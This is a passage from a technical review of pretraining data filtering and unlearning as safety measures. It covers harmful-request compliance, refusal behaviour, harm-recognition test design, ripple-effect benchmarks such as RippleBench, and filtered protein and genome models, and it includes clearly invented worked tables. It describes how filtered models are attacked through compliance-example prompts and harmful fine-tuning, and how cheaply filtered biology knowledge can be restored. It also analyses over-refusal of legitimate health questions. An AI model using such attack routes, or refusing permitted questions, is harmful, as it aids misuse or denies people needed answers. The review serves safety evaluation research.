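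The model pretrained on unfiltered text now complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the one pretrained only on text with a score of 0 complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model which has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. They also tried rewriting harmful text. Adding versions that explained the context and the risks reduced compliance to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals reduced it to 25.1%, and adding educational texts about why the content was harmful reduced it to 20.0%.

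The increase of five points comes from a single comparison and could be partly chance. It also measures behaviour, and a model may recognise a request as harmful and comply anyway. O'Brien and colleagues later attacked two of these models, one filtered and one unfiltered. The two models had similar average scores on general benchmarks, but the filtered one was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance with harmful requests and only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful examples. O'Brien and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently.

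### Models without medical text

The models that Rathi and Radford trained without medical text were mostly good at refusing medical questions, even though the results on toxicity suggest that a model trained without dangerous biology might be bad at refusing questions about it.

The researchers first trained probes to tell medical tokens from non-medical ones. The probes worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew. The researchers then taught their largest models to refuse consumer health questions while answering general instructions normally, and tested them on new examples of both.

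The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing general instructions notably more often. The model trained with token masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did worst. It refused general instructions almost as often as health questions, so it had largely failed to learn which ones to refuse. It did somewhat better when the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single marker instead of a sentence. Developers who filter whole documents, as many do, can't assume that the good result for token removal applies to their models.

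Rathi and Radford attribute the difference between their results and those of the toxicity studies to what the model saw in training. A model trained without medical text can refuse health questions because their vocabulary is unfamiliar. Toxic messages mostly use words the model may have read many times in harmless sentences, so unfamiliarity doesn't help it recognise an insult.

If this explanation is right, a filtered model should have trouble distinguishing two removed subjects, because both are unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford tested this by training probes to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease. The probes did much worse on models trained with token filtering than on the unfiltered model. They also did worse than on the model trained with document filtering, which had probably learned more medicine. Rathi and Radford ran this test only on their smallest models,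 so the gap might narrow in larger ones, as it did for medical and non-medical text.

For a bioweapons filter, the important distinction is between harmful and legitimate requests within the same subject, since vaccine researchers and attackers may want the same facts. A model that refuses whatever is unfamiliar would refuse both, and might also refuse a nurse's question about vaccines if the filter had removed much of the text on that subject. Rathi and Radford compared refusals of health questions with refusals of general instructions, but didn't include a neighboring subject such as biology, where wrongful refusals would be most likely.

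### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues speculate about another way to reconcile these findings. They distinguish precise knowledge, such as the facts needed for a laboratory procedure, from propensities, which are behavioral tendencies such as insulting people or trying to comply with harmful requests. They suggest that filtering can durably suppress precise knowledge because it comes from a small part of the training text. Propensities don't require such knowledge, so a filter can't keep them out in the same way, and a model may need to understand harmful behavior to resist it.

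Much of the evidence fits this account. Their own filtered models resisted long attempts to teach them the missing biology, while Maini and colleagues' filtered model could easily be prompted to comply with harmful requests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also supports the part about propensities, since it found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved models' behavior more than filtering out discussion of AI misbehavior. Many of the added documents described a system that considers a harmful action and decides against it.

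The toxicity studies show that filtering can reduce a propensity. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter roughly halved toxic output, and Li and colleagues' clean model was the less toxic of the two until they intervened. The proposal therefore works better as a claim about how durable filtering's effects are. A few examples in a prompt may bring out a tendency in a model that has already learned the words, but they can't supply thousands of missing facts.

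The studies are hard to compare directly because their filters, model sizes and attacks all differed. A fairer test would train two otherwise identical models, one on data filtered for toxicity and the other on data filtered for biology, then attack both in the same ways.

Harm recognition can depend on either kind of learning, so the distinction also doesn't settle how filtering affects it. A model needs exposure to how people insult each other to recognise a disguised insult, and it may need precise knowledge of virology to recognise that an innocent-looking virology request is dangerous. A filter that successfully removes the virology knowledge could therefore leave the model able to identify the subject but unable to judge the request.

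### Designing a harm-recognition test

A test of harm recognition needs a matched pair of models, one filtered and one unfiltered, and categories of harm that neither the filter nor the later safety training used. Suppose a developer has filtered out dangerous virology and then trained the model to refuse requests about enhancing viruses. Testing it on more of those requests would mainly show whether it had learned to refuse them. The test could instead use attempts to hide an outbreak from health authorities or to tamper with vaccine supplies. People, or at least a classifier that played no part in filtering, should label the examples so that the test doesn't share the filter's mistakes.

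Each harmful request needs to be paired with a harmless one that covers the same topic and shares much of its vocabulary. For example, a request for ways to stop a hospital noticing a cluster of infections could be paired with a question about how hospitals notice clusters that staff fail to report. To check the matching, the developer can train a simple classifier on word counts alone. If it separates the two groups well, their vocabulary differs too much and the pairs need rewriting. Maini and colleagues used PHTest, a related set of harmless requests that sound harmful, and graded the answers as helpful, unhelpful, partly refused or fully refused. The same grades would work for the harmless half of this test.

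The developer should score separately whether a filtered model can recognise that a request concerns infectious disease (a coarse distinction) and whether it can tell harmful requests about infectious disease from harmless ones (a fine distinction). Rathi and Radford's results suggest that a filtered model could pass the first test but fail the second.

There are three ways to run the test, and they can give different results:

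- **Few-shot:** The evaluator shows the model a few solved examples and asks for a yes or no, as Li and colleagues did. This measures what the model can do without further training, but a weak model may fail because it doesn't follow the format.
- **Probe:** A simple classifier reads the model's activations. This can reveal information the model has but doesn't use in its answers.
- **Fine-tuned:** The evaluator trains the model on labeled examples first, as Longpre and colleagues did. This is closest to how a moderation team would use it, but plentiful training can hide what pretraining left out, so it is worth repeating with, say, 100 and 10,000 examples.

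In each version, the model or probe should give every request a harm score, such as the probability of answering "yes". Accuracy depends on the cutoff above which a score counts as harmful. Suppose the unfiltered model gives every harmful request a score of 0.70 and every harmless one 0.40, while the filtered model gives 0.45 and 0.15. With a cutoff of 0.5, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although the filtered model separates the two groups just as well. Lowering the filtered model's cutoff to 0.3 would bring its accuracy back to 100%.

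The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A model that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. In the example above, both models get 1.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a matched pair of models on 200 harmful requests about infectious disease, 200 matched harmless ones, and 1,800 harmless requests on other subjects. The results below are invented.

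| Measure | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease against other subjects, AUC | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Harmful against harmless on other subjects, AUC | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Harmful against matched harmless, AUC | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Harmful against all harmless, AUC | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Matched harmless requests flagged when the cutoff catches 90% of harmful ones | 35% | 71% |

The filtered model still recognises the topic but is much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones within it. Like the MMLU average, the combined AUC of 0.96 hides most of the loss. It is a weighted average of the two AUCs above it, 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.99, because 90% of the harmless requests are on other subjects.

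The last row shows that when the filtered model is set to catch 90% of harmful requests, it also flags 71% of the matched harmless ones, twice as many as before filtering. If the model refused whatever it flagged, many nurses and vaccine researchers with legitimate questions would get no answer.

The other versions of the test would help the developer decide what to do. If these are few-shot results and a probe on the filtered model scores 0.87, the model probably still contains the relevant information, and a little fine-tuning may be enough to make it use that information. If the probe also scores about 0.70 and fine-tuning barely helps, the model probably lacks the information needed to classify these requests. The developer could then restore some of the removed text in rewritten form, as Maini and colleagues did, or classify the requests with a separate model trained on unfiltered text.

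## Tests graded by distance from the removed topic

Studies of filtering usually score the removed subject and one or two others picked by hand, such as biology when the target is medicine. With so few subjects, a reader can't tell how far a loss extends or how quickly it fades. In a test graded by distance, the evaluator collects questions on many topics, measures how far each topic is from the target domain, and plots the change in score between two models against that distance. This plot is the distance curve. A filter with no side effects would produce a large drop at the target and none elsewhere, while collateral loss would appear as a gradual slope.

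Researchers developed such tests for unlearning and for model editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model. Nobody appears to have published a distance curve for a language model trained on filtered data, so most of the evidence comes from these two fields.

### Removed sets and retained sets

A typical unlearning study scores a model on a forget set, which covers what the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents everything else. The retain set is often MMLU. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) uses it this way, and *ICCU* (2026) pools all 57 MMLU subjects to detect collateral damage.

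*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced WMDP-Bio, also reports scores for a few MMLU subjects separately. The researchers used unlearning to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity from two chat models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
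| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Zephyr's overall MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points, while its virology score fell to chance. Virology makes up 1.2% of the questions, so its drop accounts for about 0.35 of those 1.5 points. Zephyr's college biology score barely changed. Yi's fell by 6 points, which could be noise, since an unpaired comparison on 144 questions needs a difference of about 8 points to show a real change. Because MMLU's virology questions are introductory, Li and colleagues conclude that their method removes too much.

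Accuracy can fall more on a neighbouring subject than on the target. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues unlearned international and professional law from Zephyr. Accuracy on those subjects fell from 56.7% to 22.9%, and accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. Unlearning physics lowered scores on related mathematics by only about one point, but they were already fairly close to chance.

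In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, used GPT-4 to write 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on this material. They then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They also tested the models on three further sets of questions, chosen to lie at increasing distances from the forgotten ones: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. When Llama-2-7B unlearned 10 authors with one common method, its answers got much worse on the remaining invented authors and somewhat worse on real authors, but hardly changed on world facts.

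TOFU combines nine scores from these three sets with a harmonic mean, which a single low score can pull down sharply. If eight scores are 0.9 and one is 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.48. This makes a local collapse harder to miss, but the combined number doesn't show which score fell. The sets are also small. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists 100 questions on real authors and 117 on world facts. If a model answered half of 100 questions correctly, an unpaired comparison would detect a fall only if it were about 14 points or more.

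The term "ripple effect" comes from model editing. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the ripple effect of an edit as the set of other facts that must change to stay consistent with it. If an edit changes Lionel Messi's team, for example, the model's answer about which league he plays in should change too. The paper introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits with test questions on facts up to two steps away in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, such as a footballer and his team. Editing methods usually changed the chosen fact but often failed to update the facts that followed from it. Four of the benchmark's six criteria test for these wanted changes, and the other two check that other facts stay the same. RippleEdits therefore mostly tests whether an edit spreads far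 enough, whereas the concern with filtering is that its effects spread too far.

### How RippleBench works

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any unintended change in related knowledge and measures that change as a continuous curve. Its framework has three definitions.

The knowledge change (they call it the knowledge-delta) compares a model before and after an intervention on one concept:

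Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c)

Here θ is the original model, θ′ is the altered one, and U measures performance on concept c, such as accuracy. A positive Δ means the altered model performs worse on that concept. If the original model answers four of five questions on herd immunity correctly and the altered model answers three, Δ is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

The semantic distance d(c, c′) is any non-negative number that expresses how far concept c′ is from the target c. It needn't be a distance in the mathematical sense, so the distance from anthrax to vaccines may differ from the distance from vaccines to anthrax.

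The ripple effect is the average knowledge change at each distance x:

R(x) = E[Δ(c′) | d(c, c′) = x]

The average covers all concepts at distance x from the target in some body of knowledge, so R is a curve rather than a single score.

Rinberg and colleagues automated the production of such tests in four stages:

1. **Topic extraction.** A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads each of the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio and names its main topic. A question about how anthrax toxin forms becomes *Bacillus anthracis*. This gives 584 different seed topics.
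2. **Neighbour retrieval.** A search system ranks Wikipedia articles by their similarity to each seed topic and returns the nearest 1,000.
3. **Question writing.** Claude extracts five to ten facts from each article and turns them into five multiple-choice questions.
4. **Evaluation.** Both models answer all the questions, and the evaluator averages the knowledge changes at each distance.

The resulting dataset has 352,961 different questions and covers 999 steps of distance, with about 2,600 to 2,750 questions at each step. That would be enough for an unpaired comparison at a single step to detect a fall of two to three points if all the answers were independent, but they aren't quite, because each article supplies five questions.

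Most articles are neighbours of several seed topics, and Rinberg and colleagues count an article's questions at every distance where it appears, so each question appears nearly eight times on average. This blurs the curve. For example, an article on influenza might rank third for one seed topic and 600th for another. Unlearning targets all the seed topics together, so the model may do badly on that article, and the loss then appears at both distances. Rinberg and colleagues mention using only the smallest distance instead. This would be better for a filter aimed at one domain, since the relevant distance is to the nearest part of that domain.

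### Eight unlearning methods

Rinberg and colleagues ran the test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and eight versions of it, each altered by a different unlearning method. All eight versions lost accuracy near the target, and nearly all were more accurate farther from it. The original model's accuracy stayed high at every distance.

With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that lacks knowledge of the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance from the removed topic increased. TAR is designed to make unlearning hard to reverse, and GradDiff raises the loss on unwanted text while keeping it low on other text. Both caused steep drops that persisted at every distance. Circuit breaking, mentioned earlier, left accuracy on distant topics close to the original. Rinberg and colleagues publish the accuracy curves only as graphs, so the exact size of each drop is hard to read.

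Earlier work tested the same eight methods on MMLU and, according to Rinberg and colleagues, reported only minimal loss. Both results can be correct, because the 1,000 articles nearest to a bioweapons topic contain far more biology and medicine than MMLU does. The persistent drops from TAR and GradDiff are harder to reconcile with a stable MMLU score, since a loss on truly unrelated topics should lower that score too. Counting articles at several distances may explain part of this discrepancy, because it makes some damage near the target appear far from it.

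The curves seem to depend more on the method than on the model. ELM gave nearly identical curves on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. Rinberg and colleagues list runs on all four model families only for ELM. They also tested RMU, which they credit to the WMDP paper, on Llama and Zephyr. If filters' curves are as stable across models, a developer could measure a filter's curve on a small matched pair and expect a similar shape in a larger model. The evidence on model size from filtering experiments is too mixed to assume that they are.

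### The gap between WMDP and its nearest neighbours

Most of the methods lowered accuracy on the original WMDP-Bio questions much more than on questions about the closest Wikipedia topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and suggest that the methods suppress particular wordings but leave much of the underlying knowledge intact. If so, a developer who tested only on WMDP-Bio would overestimate how much knowledge a model had lost.

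The gap has other possible causes. Experts wrote the WMDP questions to test specialised knowledge, whereas Claude wrote the neighbouring ones from Wikipedia articles, which mostly contain widely repeated facts. A model could lose the specialised facts and keep the common ones even if the wording made no difference. Li and colleagues also trained their unlearning method on the research papers behind the questions, not on the questions themselves, so it could not have learned their exact wording. The gap is also considerably smaller when distance is measured by text similarity instead of search rank.

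An evaluator could separate these explanations by writing new expert-level questions on the seed topics and comparing the unlearned model's scores on the new and original questions. If the model did much better on the new questions, wording would be the likely cause.

### Checking the distances with people

Rinberg and colleagues paid 61 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check each stage of the process, and collected more than 5,200 responses. In one task, participants saw a seed topic and two of its neighbours and chose the more closely related one. When one neighbour was among the ten nearest and the other was distant, 85 to 97% of the answers agreed with the ranking. When both were distant, agreement fell to chance. The ranking can therefore sort topics into broad bands, but it can't reliably show that a topic ranked 600th is closer to the seed than one ranked 700th.

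In another task, participants answered the generated questions. They scored 71 to 76% when they could see the facts behind each question and 46 to 48% when they couldn't. This gap was about the same at all distances, so a slope in a model's curve is unlikely to arise just because questions get easier farther from the target. Most participants weren't biologists, and the researchers gave them only the easier biology questions or questions on school subjects. The task therefore provides weaker evidence about specialised questions close to the target, where a filter would probably do the most harm.

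The choice of answers also needs care, since B or C is correct in 82% of the questions and a model that always picked C would score 44%.

### Choosing a measure of distance

RippleBench measures distance mainly by embedding similarity. An embedding model converts each article into a list of numbers so that articles on similar subjects get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats two lists as vectors and is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower otherwise. This works on any text, but the embeddings reflect which words occur together as well as real relationships between subjects.

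The ranking clearly fails for Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military used. The nearest article is about an album of the same name, and "Orange (word)", "Blood orange" and "Orange (colour)" rank fifth, sixth and seventh. Questions on fruit and music would count as close to chemical weapons, and their scores would make the damage near the target look smaller than it was.

The same search rank, meaning an article's position in the list of neighbours, can indicate different degrees of relevance for different topics. Influenza has so many related articles that the 400th may still be relevant, while a topic with little coverage, such as the Hadza people of Tanzania, may have no relevant articles left by the 50th. For influenza B virus, articles on other viruses fill many of the top places, and "Herd immunity" and "Immunoglobulin E" appear only between ranks 250 and 500, so an evaluator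 who stopped at the 100 nearest articles could miss much of immunology.

A knowledge graph offers a more explicit measure of distance, the number of links between two things, but it may not predict damage. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, edited facts in GPT2-XL, an older and fairly small model, and measured the change in perplexity on other facts. After 200 closely grouped edits with a method called MEMIT, perplexity changed by −0.66 for facts one link away, +0.34 for facts two links away, and +2.61 for facts with no connection, so the damage was greatest for the unconnected facts. When they instead linked facts with similar embeddings and counted steps in that graph, the changes from nearest to farthest were +1.18, +0.31 and −0.80, so damage decreased with distance. Some other editing methods they tested showed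 no clear order on either measure.

More recent unlearning studies support measuring distance by similarity inside the model. In *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), retained examples deteriorated more when their internal representations were closer to those of the forgotten examples. *GONE* (2026) found a 10% gap in the probability of correct answers between the quarter of retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones and the quarter least similar. Evaluators could also compare two facts' gradients, the directions in which training on each fact would push the model's parameters. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examines how well gradient similarity predicts how an edit to one fact spreads to others. For a filtered model, an evaluator could compute these measures on its unfiltered counterpart, which has learned both the removed topic and the subject being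 tested.

With data filtering, the evaluator can also use the filter's own score to measure distance, which isn't possible with unlearning. The evaluator runs the classifier on each question, or on the article behind it, and treats a high score as a short distance. The score relates directly to what the filter removed, but any blind spot in the filter carries over to the test. Suppose the filter removed several vaccine papers because each contained one paragraph on enhancing a virus. A question about the vaccine might score low and count as distant, even though the filter removed most of the papers with the answer.

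A developer with access to the training text could measure exposure more directly by finding the documents that contain each answer and calculating what share of them the filter removed. This takes more work, and finding every relevant document is difficult. But it would distinguish questions about widely repeated facts from questions about facts found in only a few papers, even when both are equally close to the target by embedding similarity.

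### From unlearning to filtering

Unlearning alters a model that already knows the subject, so its curves could differ from those for filtering. A study of image recognition suggests that they do.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, trained image classifiers and then tried to make them forget half of their training images of couches. For comparison, they trained new models from scratch with those images filtered out. Models that had undergone influence unlearning, one of the methods tested, scored only 0.6 points lower than the new models on all test images (71.5% against 72.1%), but 17.6 points lower on couches (32.0% against 49.6%).

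Dolgova and Stich also prove why this happens in a simple case, where they unlearn one example from a linear model by raising the loss on it. To a first approximation, this adds error on another example, compared with retraining, in proportion to the square of the inner product of the two examples' representations. If all representations have the same length, an example with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the deleted one has four times as much extra error as one with 0.3. Filtering avoids this kind of damage because it never trains the model to raise its loss on the deleted example.

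The result doesn't hold for every method. On test images of couches, three of the six standard methods tested did worse than retraining, and three did as well or better. Removing random images of one object also differs from removing most of the text on a subject.

Unlearning experiments on language models provide a rough comparison at greater distances. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject groups and unlearned 100 different sets of passages. With gradient ascent, a blunt method that raises the loss on unwanted text, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forgotten passages, 3.80 times on other passages from the same group, and 2.42 times on passages from the other groups. In a multiple-choice test of the same method, accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points, respectively. The damage shrank with distance but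 still reached unrelated subjects.

The logarithm of a perplexity ratio is a rise in loss, so these figures can be compared with the filtering results from Glarou and Jaggi. With gradient ascent, loss on the same subject rose about 0.8 times as much as loss on the forgotten passages, and loss on other subjects rose about 0.5 times as much. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medicine, loss on biology answers rose 0.24 to 0.35 times as much as loss on medical answers, and loss on general questions hardly changed. The effects of filtering therefore appear much more local. The comparison is rough because gradient ascent is unusually destructive, and because passages from the same group are probably closer to each other than biology is to medicine. The two gentler methods that Su and colleagues tested had much smaller effects.

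A filter's curve seems likely to differ in three ways. Far from the target, the filtered model might score slightly better than the unfiltered one, since filtering lowered the loss on general topics in Shilov and colleagues' experiment. At middle distances, the curve might be uneven, since the knowledge lost depends on which facts happened to share a document with flagged material. Close to the target, the gap between WMDP-Bio and its neighbours might be smaller, because a filter removes a document regardless of how a later test words its questions. No published curve yet tests these predictions.

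An evaluator could run such a test on the models from O'Brien and colleagues without any new training. Those models and the RippleBench questions are public, and both projects use WMDP-Bio to define the target. The evaluator could draw one curve for filtering and another for circuit breaking, measuring each against the same unfiltered model. Comparing the models trained with different filters would show whether a stricter filter makes the curve deeper, wider or both.

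### A worked distance curve

Suppose a developer trains a matched pair of models, one on the full data and one on data with dangerous virology filtered out. The developer writes 1,000 questions for each of six bands of distance from that topic and gives them to both models. The results in the table are invented. "Lost" is the number of questions that only the unfiltered model answered correctly, and "gained" is the number that only the filtered model did. The last column gives each band's share of the questions in a general benchmark.

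| Band | Unfiltered accuracy | Lost | Gained | Change in points (95% interval) | Share of general benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous virology (target) | 55.0% | 280 | 60 | −22.0 (−25.3 to −18.7) | 0% |
| Other virology | 58.0% | 190 | 70 | −12.0 (−15.1 to −8.9) | 1% |
| Immunology and vaccines | 60.0% | 155 | 85 | −7.0 (−10.0 to −4.0) | 1% |
| Other medicine and biology | 61.0% | 120 | 95 | −2.5 (−5.4 to +0.4) | 8% |
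| Other sciences | 59.0% | 101 | 99 | −0.2 (−3.0 to +2.6) | 20% |
| Unrelated subjects | 60.0% | 98 | 103 | +0.5 (−2.3 to +3.3) | 70% |

If a test has n questions, of which L are lost and G gained, the change is (G − L)/n. Its standard error is √(L + G − (L − G)²/n)/n, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. For immunology, the standard error is √(240 − 4.9)/1,000, or 1.5 points.

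If accuracy on the general benchmark changes by the same amount in each band, the average changes by

0.01 × (−12.0) + 0.01 × (−7.0) + 0.08 × (−2.5) + 0.20 × (−0.2) + 0.70 × 0.5 = −0.08 points.

On a benchmark with 14,000 questions, the interval around that change would be about ±0.7 points. The developer could truthfully report no measurable loss, even though the filtered model's accuracy is 7 percentage points lower on the immunology questions and 12 points lower on the virology questions.

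The interval for other medicine and biology includes both no loss and a loss of 5 points, so the developer shouldn't describe this band as unharmed. Using four times as many questions would halve the width of the interval.

The intervals also assume that answers are independent. If five questions come from each article, a model that wasn't trained on the article may get several of them wrong together. The standard error then grows by a factor of √(1 + 4r), where r is the correlation between changes on questions from the same article. With r at 0.2, the factor is 1.34, and the interval for immunology widens to between −11.0 and −3.0, which is still entirely below zero.

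A distance curve also helps control for luck in training. If the filtered model were by chance one point better at everything, every band would rise by a point, but the difference between near and far bands would not change. Here the two harmless bands nearest the target fell by an average of 9.5 points, while the two farthest rose by 0.15. The difference is 9.7 points, with an interval from 6.7 to 12.6.

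Luck can also affect one subject more than others, and this comparison wouldn't remove that effect. As with counts of changed answers, the developer could get a baseline by training a second unfiltered model with a different seed. If the difference in scores between the two unfiltered models is flat across subjects, the filter is the most likely cause of the slope in the table. If that difference also dips by several points near virology, the developer would need more training runs before attributing the loss to the filter.

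## Filtered models of proteins, genomes and images

Distances between biological sequences are more objective than distances between texts, because biologists classify organisms into families and larger groups, and can align two proteins and count the matching positions. Developers have removed viral sequences from the training data of several protein and genome models, so researchers can also use these models to look for losses in performance on sequences close to the removed ones.

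A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so researchers can write a protein as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by filling in hidden letters in these strings. Biologists use these models to predict a protein's shape or the effect of a mutation, and the worry is that they could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

### Protein models trained without viruses

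In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained matched models of ESM-2, a widely used design, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their corpus held 49.9 million proteins. At each size, they compared an unfiltered model with models trained under up to four filters.

| Filter | Proteins removed | Share of corpus |
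|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have nuclei) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The widest filter removed any protein that matched a viral one at 30% or more of its positions over most of its length. About 1.9 million of the proteins it removed came from bacteria, animals and other cellular life. If the target domain is viral proteins, 82% of the removed proteins were near domain, so the filter's precision was 18%.

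The researchers measured the models' loss on hidden amino acids. They also had the models rank mutations by their likely effect and compared the ranking with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Finally, they tested how well a simple classifier could predict from the models' internal attention patterns which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

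The table shows how filtering changed the results on viral proteins. The middle column gives the additional rise in loss when the filter also removed similar proteins from other organisms.

| Parameters | Rise in loss, all viruses removed | Further rise, similar proteins also removed | Change in mutation correlation, all viruses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | <0.001 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | <0.001 | −0.002 |
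| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

The intended effect grew with model size, as it did in Rathi and Radford's language models. On 3,000 non-viral proteins, the loss stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every size. The non-viral mutation correlation changed by less than 0.009. At the two largest sizes, removing all viruses improved contact prediction on non-viral proteins by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, while the score on viral proteins fell by 1.7 and 2.8 points.

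This is good evidence that removing viruses from the training data did no broad damage. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model per setting, but a substantial drop in general performance would probably have appeared at one of the five model sizes.

### The similar proteins nobody scored separately

The 1.9 million similar proteins from cellular organisms are the closest counterpart to immunology in a bioweapons filter, since they are legitimate material that resembles the target. Maiwald and colleagues did not score them separately but counted them among the non-viral proteins, of which they make up about 4%.

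The similar proteins are few enough that an average could hide worse performance on them. In a larger check on about 246,000 non-viral proteins, the widest filter raised the 650-million-parameter model's loss by 0.002. If all of that rise came from the similar proteins, the loss on them rose by about 0.05, a third of the 0.147 rise on viral proteins in the same check. The 0.002 rise may also be noise, because the filter that removed only viruses lowered the non-viral loss by a similar amount.

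There is some reason to expect a real loss on cellular proteins. Removing the similar proteins made the models worse at predicting viral ones, so the models had been using what they learned from one group to predict the other. At 3 billion parameters, this increased the effect of removing the viruses by half. If learning from viruses also helps models predict cellular proteins, even a filter that removed only viruses would do some damage there, and the damage might grow with model size. The researchers could check by scoring the similar proteins in bands of sequence identity to produce a distance curve. Outsiders can't easily do this because the team has withheld the trained models as a precaution.

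The study does report results for another kind of neighbor, virus families that a filter left in the training data. At 650 million parameters, the two narrower filters mostly reduced performance on the families they removed and had little effect on the rest. Most of the kept families that seemed to get worse had few test proteins, so their estimates are noisy.

However, this test was unlikely to detect much harm from filtering. When the researchers removed every virus from the training data, the model's loss on viruses of bacteria and unclassified viruses rose by only 0.029. Training on those proteins directly had helped the model little, so removing their distant relatives could hardly have hurt it much.

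The average over viral proteins is also misleading. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for about 77.5% of the total rise in loss across viral families with at least 20 test proteins. The unfiltered models predicted this family best, so its loss had the most room to rise. At 650 million parameters, removing all viruses from the training data raised the loss by 0.361 on the test group that contains most of the retroviruses, by 0.070 on a group of officially listed pathogens, and by 0.008 on influenza A. A developer who saw only the average rise of 0.125 might think the filter had made the model noticeably worse at influenza.

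A biologist who needs the missing knowledge can restore it by training the model further on the removed proteins. This cost less than $80 in computing even for the largest model, so the filter is a weak barrier to misuse. At 650 million parameters, restoring performance on viral proteins raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, more than the filter had raised it.

### Two released models

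ESM3-open is a 1.4-billion-parameter protein model that EvolutionaryScale developed and released for academic research. Hayes (2025), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, describes the model's training-data filter, which treated similar proteins in the opposite way. Its list of viral proteins included only those that matched almost nothing outside viruses. Leaving out viral proteins with close counterparts in bacteria or animals also protected those counterparts from removal. A second list covered organisms and toxins that the US government controls as potential weapons. The filter removed every training sequence that closely matched an entry on either list, 10.6 million in all, or well under 1% of the data.

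The developers also trained an unfiltered model with the same amount of computing power. On 28 sets of mutation measurements from viral proteins, the average correlation fell from 0.28 without the filter to 0.17 with it, about what a simple table of amino acid substitutions achieves. On 189 sets from other proteins, it fell from 0.46 to 0.45. For viral proteins, accuracy in predicting structure fell less than the correlation did, from 0.60 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

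Hayes gives an average score for non-viral proteins but no separate score for non-viral relatives of the controlled organisms, which are an obvious place to look for side effects. The second list contained 147,000 non-viral proteins, and the controlled organisms include the bacterium that causes anthrax. That bacterium shares most of its proteins with relatives that live in ordinary soil, so the filter would have removed many of those relatives' proteins as close matches.

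Evo 2 works on DNA instead of proteins. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, the larger trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. They left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data but kept those of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. As intended, the model predicted the excluded genomes badly, its predictions for mutations in human viruses did not correlate with laboratory results, and the human viral proteins it generated were close to random.

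Of the viruses that remained in the training data, phages are the closest to those filtered out. Evo 2 still matched its predecessor, Evo 1, at predicting which genes bacteria and phages need to survive. The researchers made these predictions by inserting errors into genes and measuring the probability the model assigned to the result.

This result is weak evidence that the exclusion had no side effects, because Evo 1 was trained without the same viruses. If the exclusion made both models slightly worse at phages, their scores would still match. Brixi and colleagues compare Evo 2 with other models but not with an unfiltered version of itself. The closest available comparison is the ESM-2 filter for viruses of eukaryotes, which removed much the same data and had little effect on the families it kept. However, those models were far smaller, and the limits described above apply.

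### Removing unsafe images

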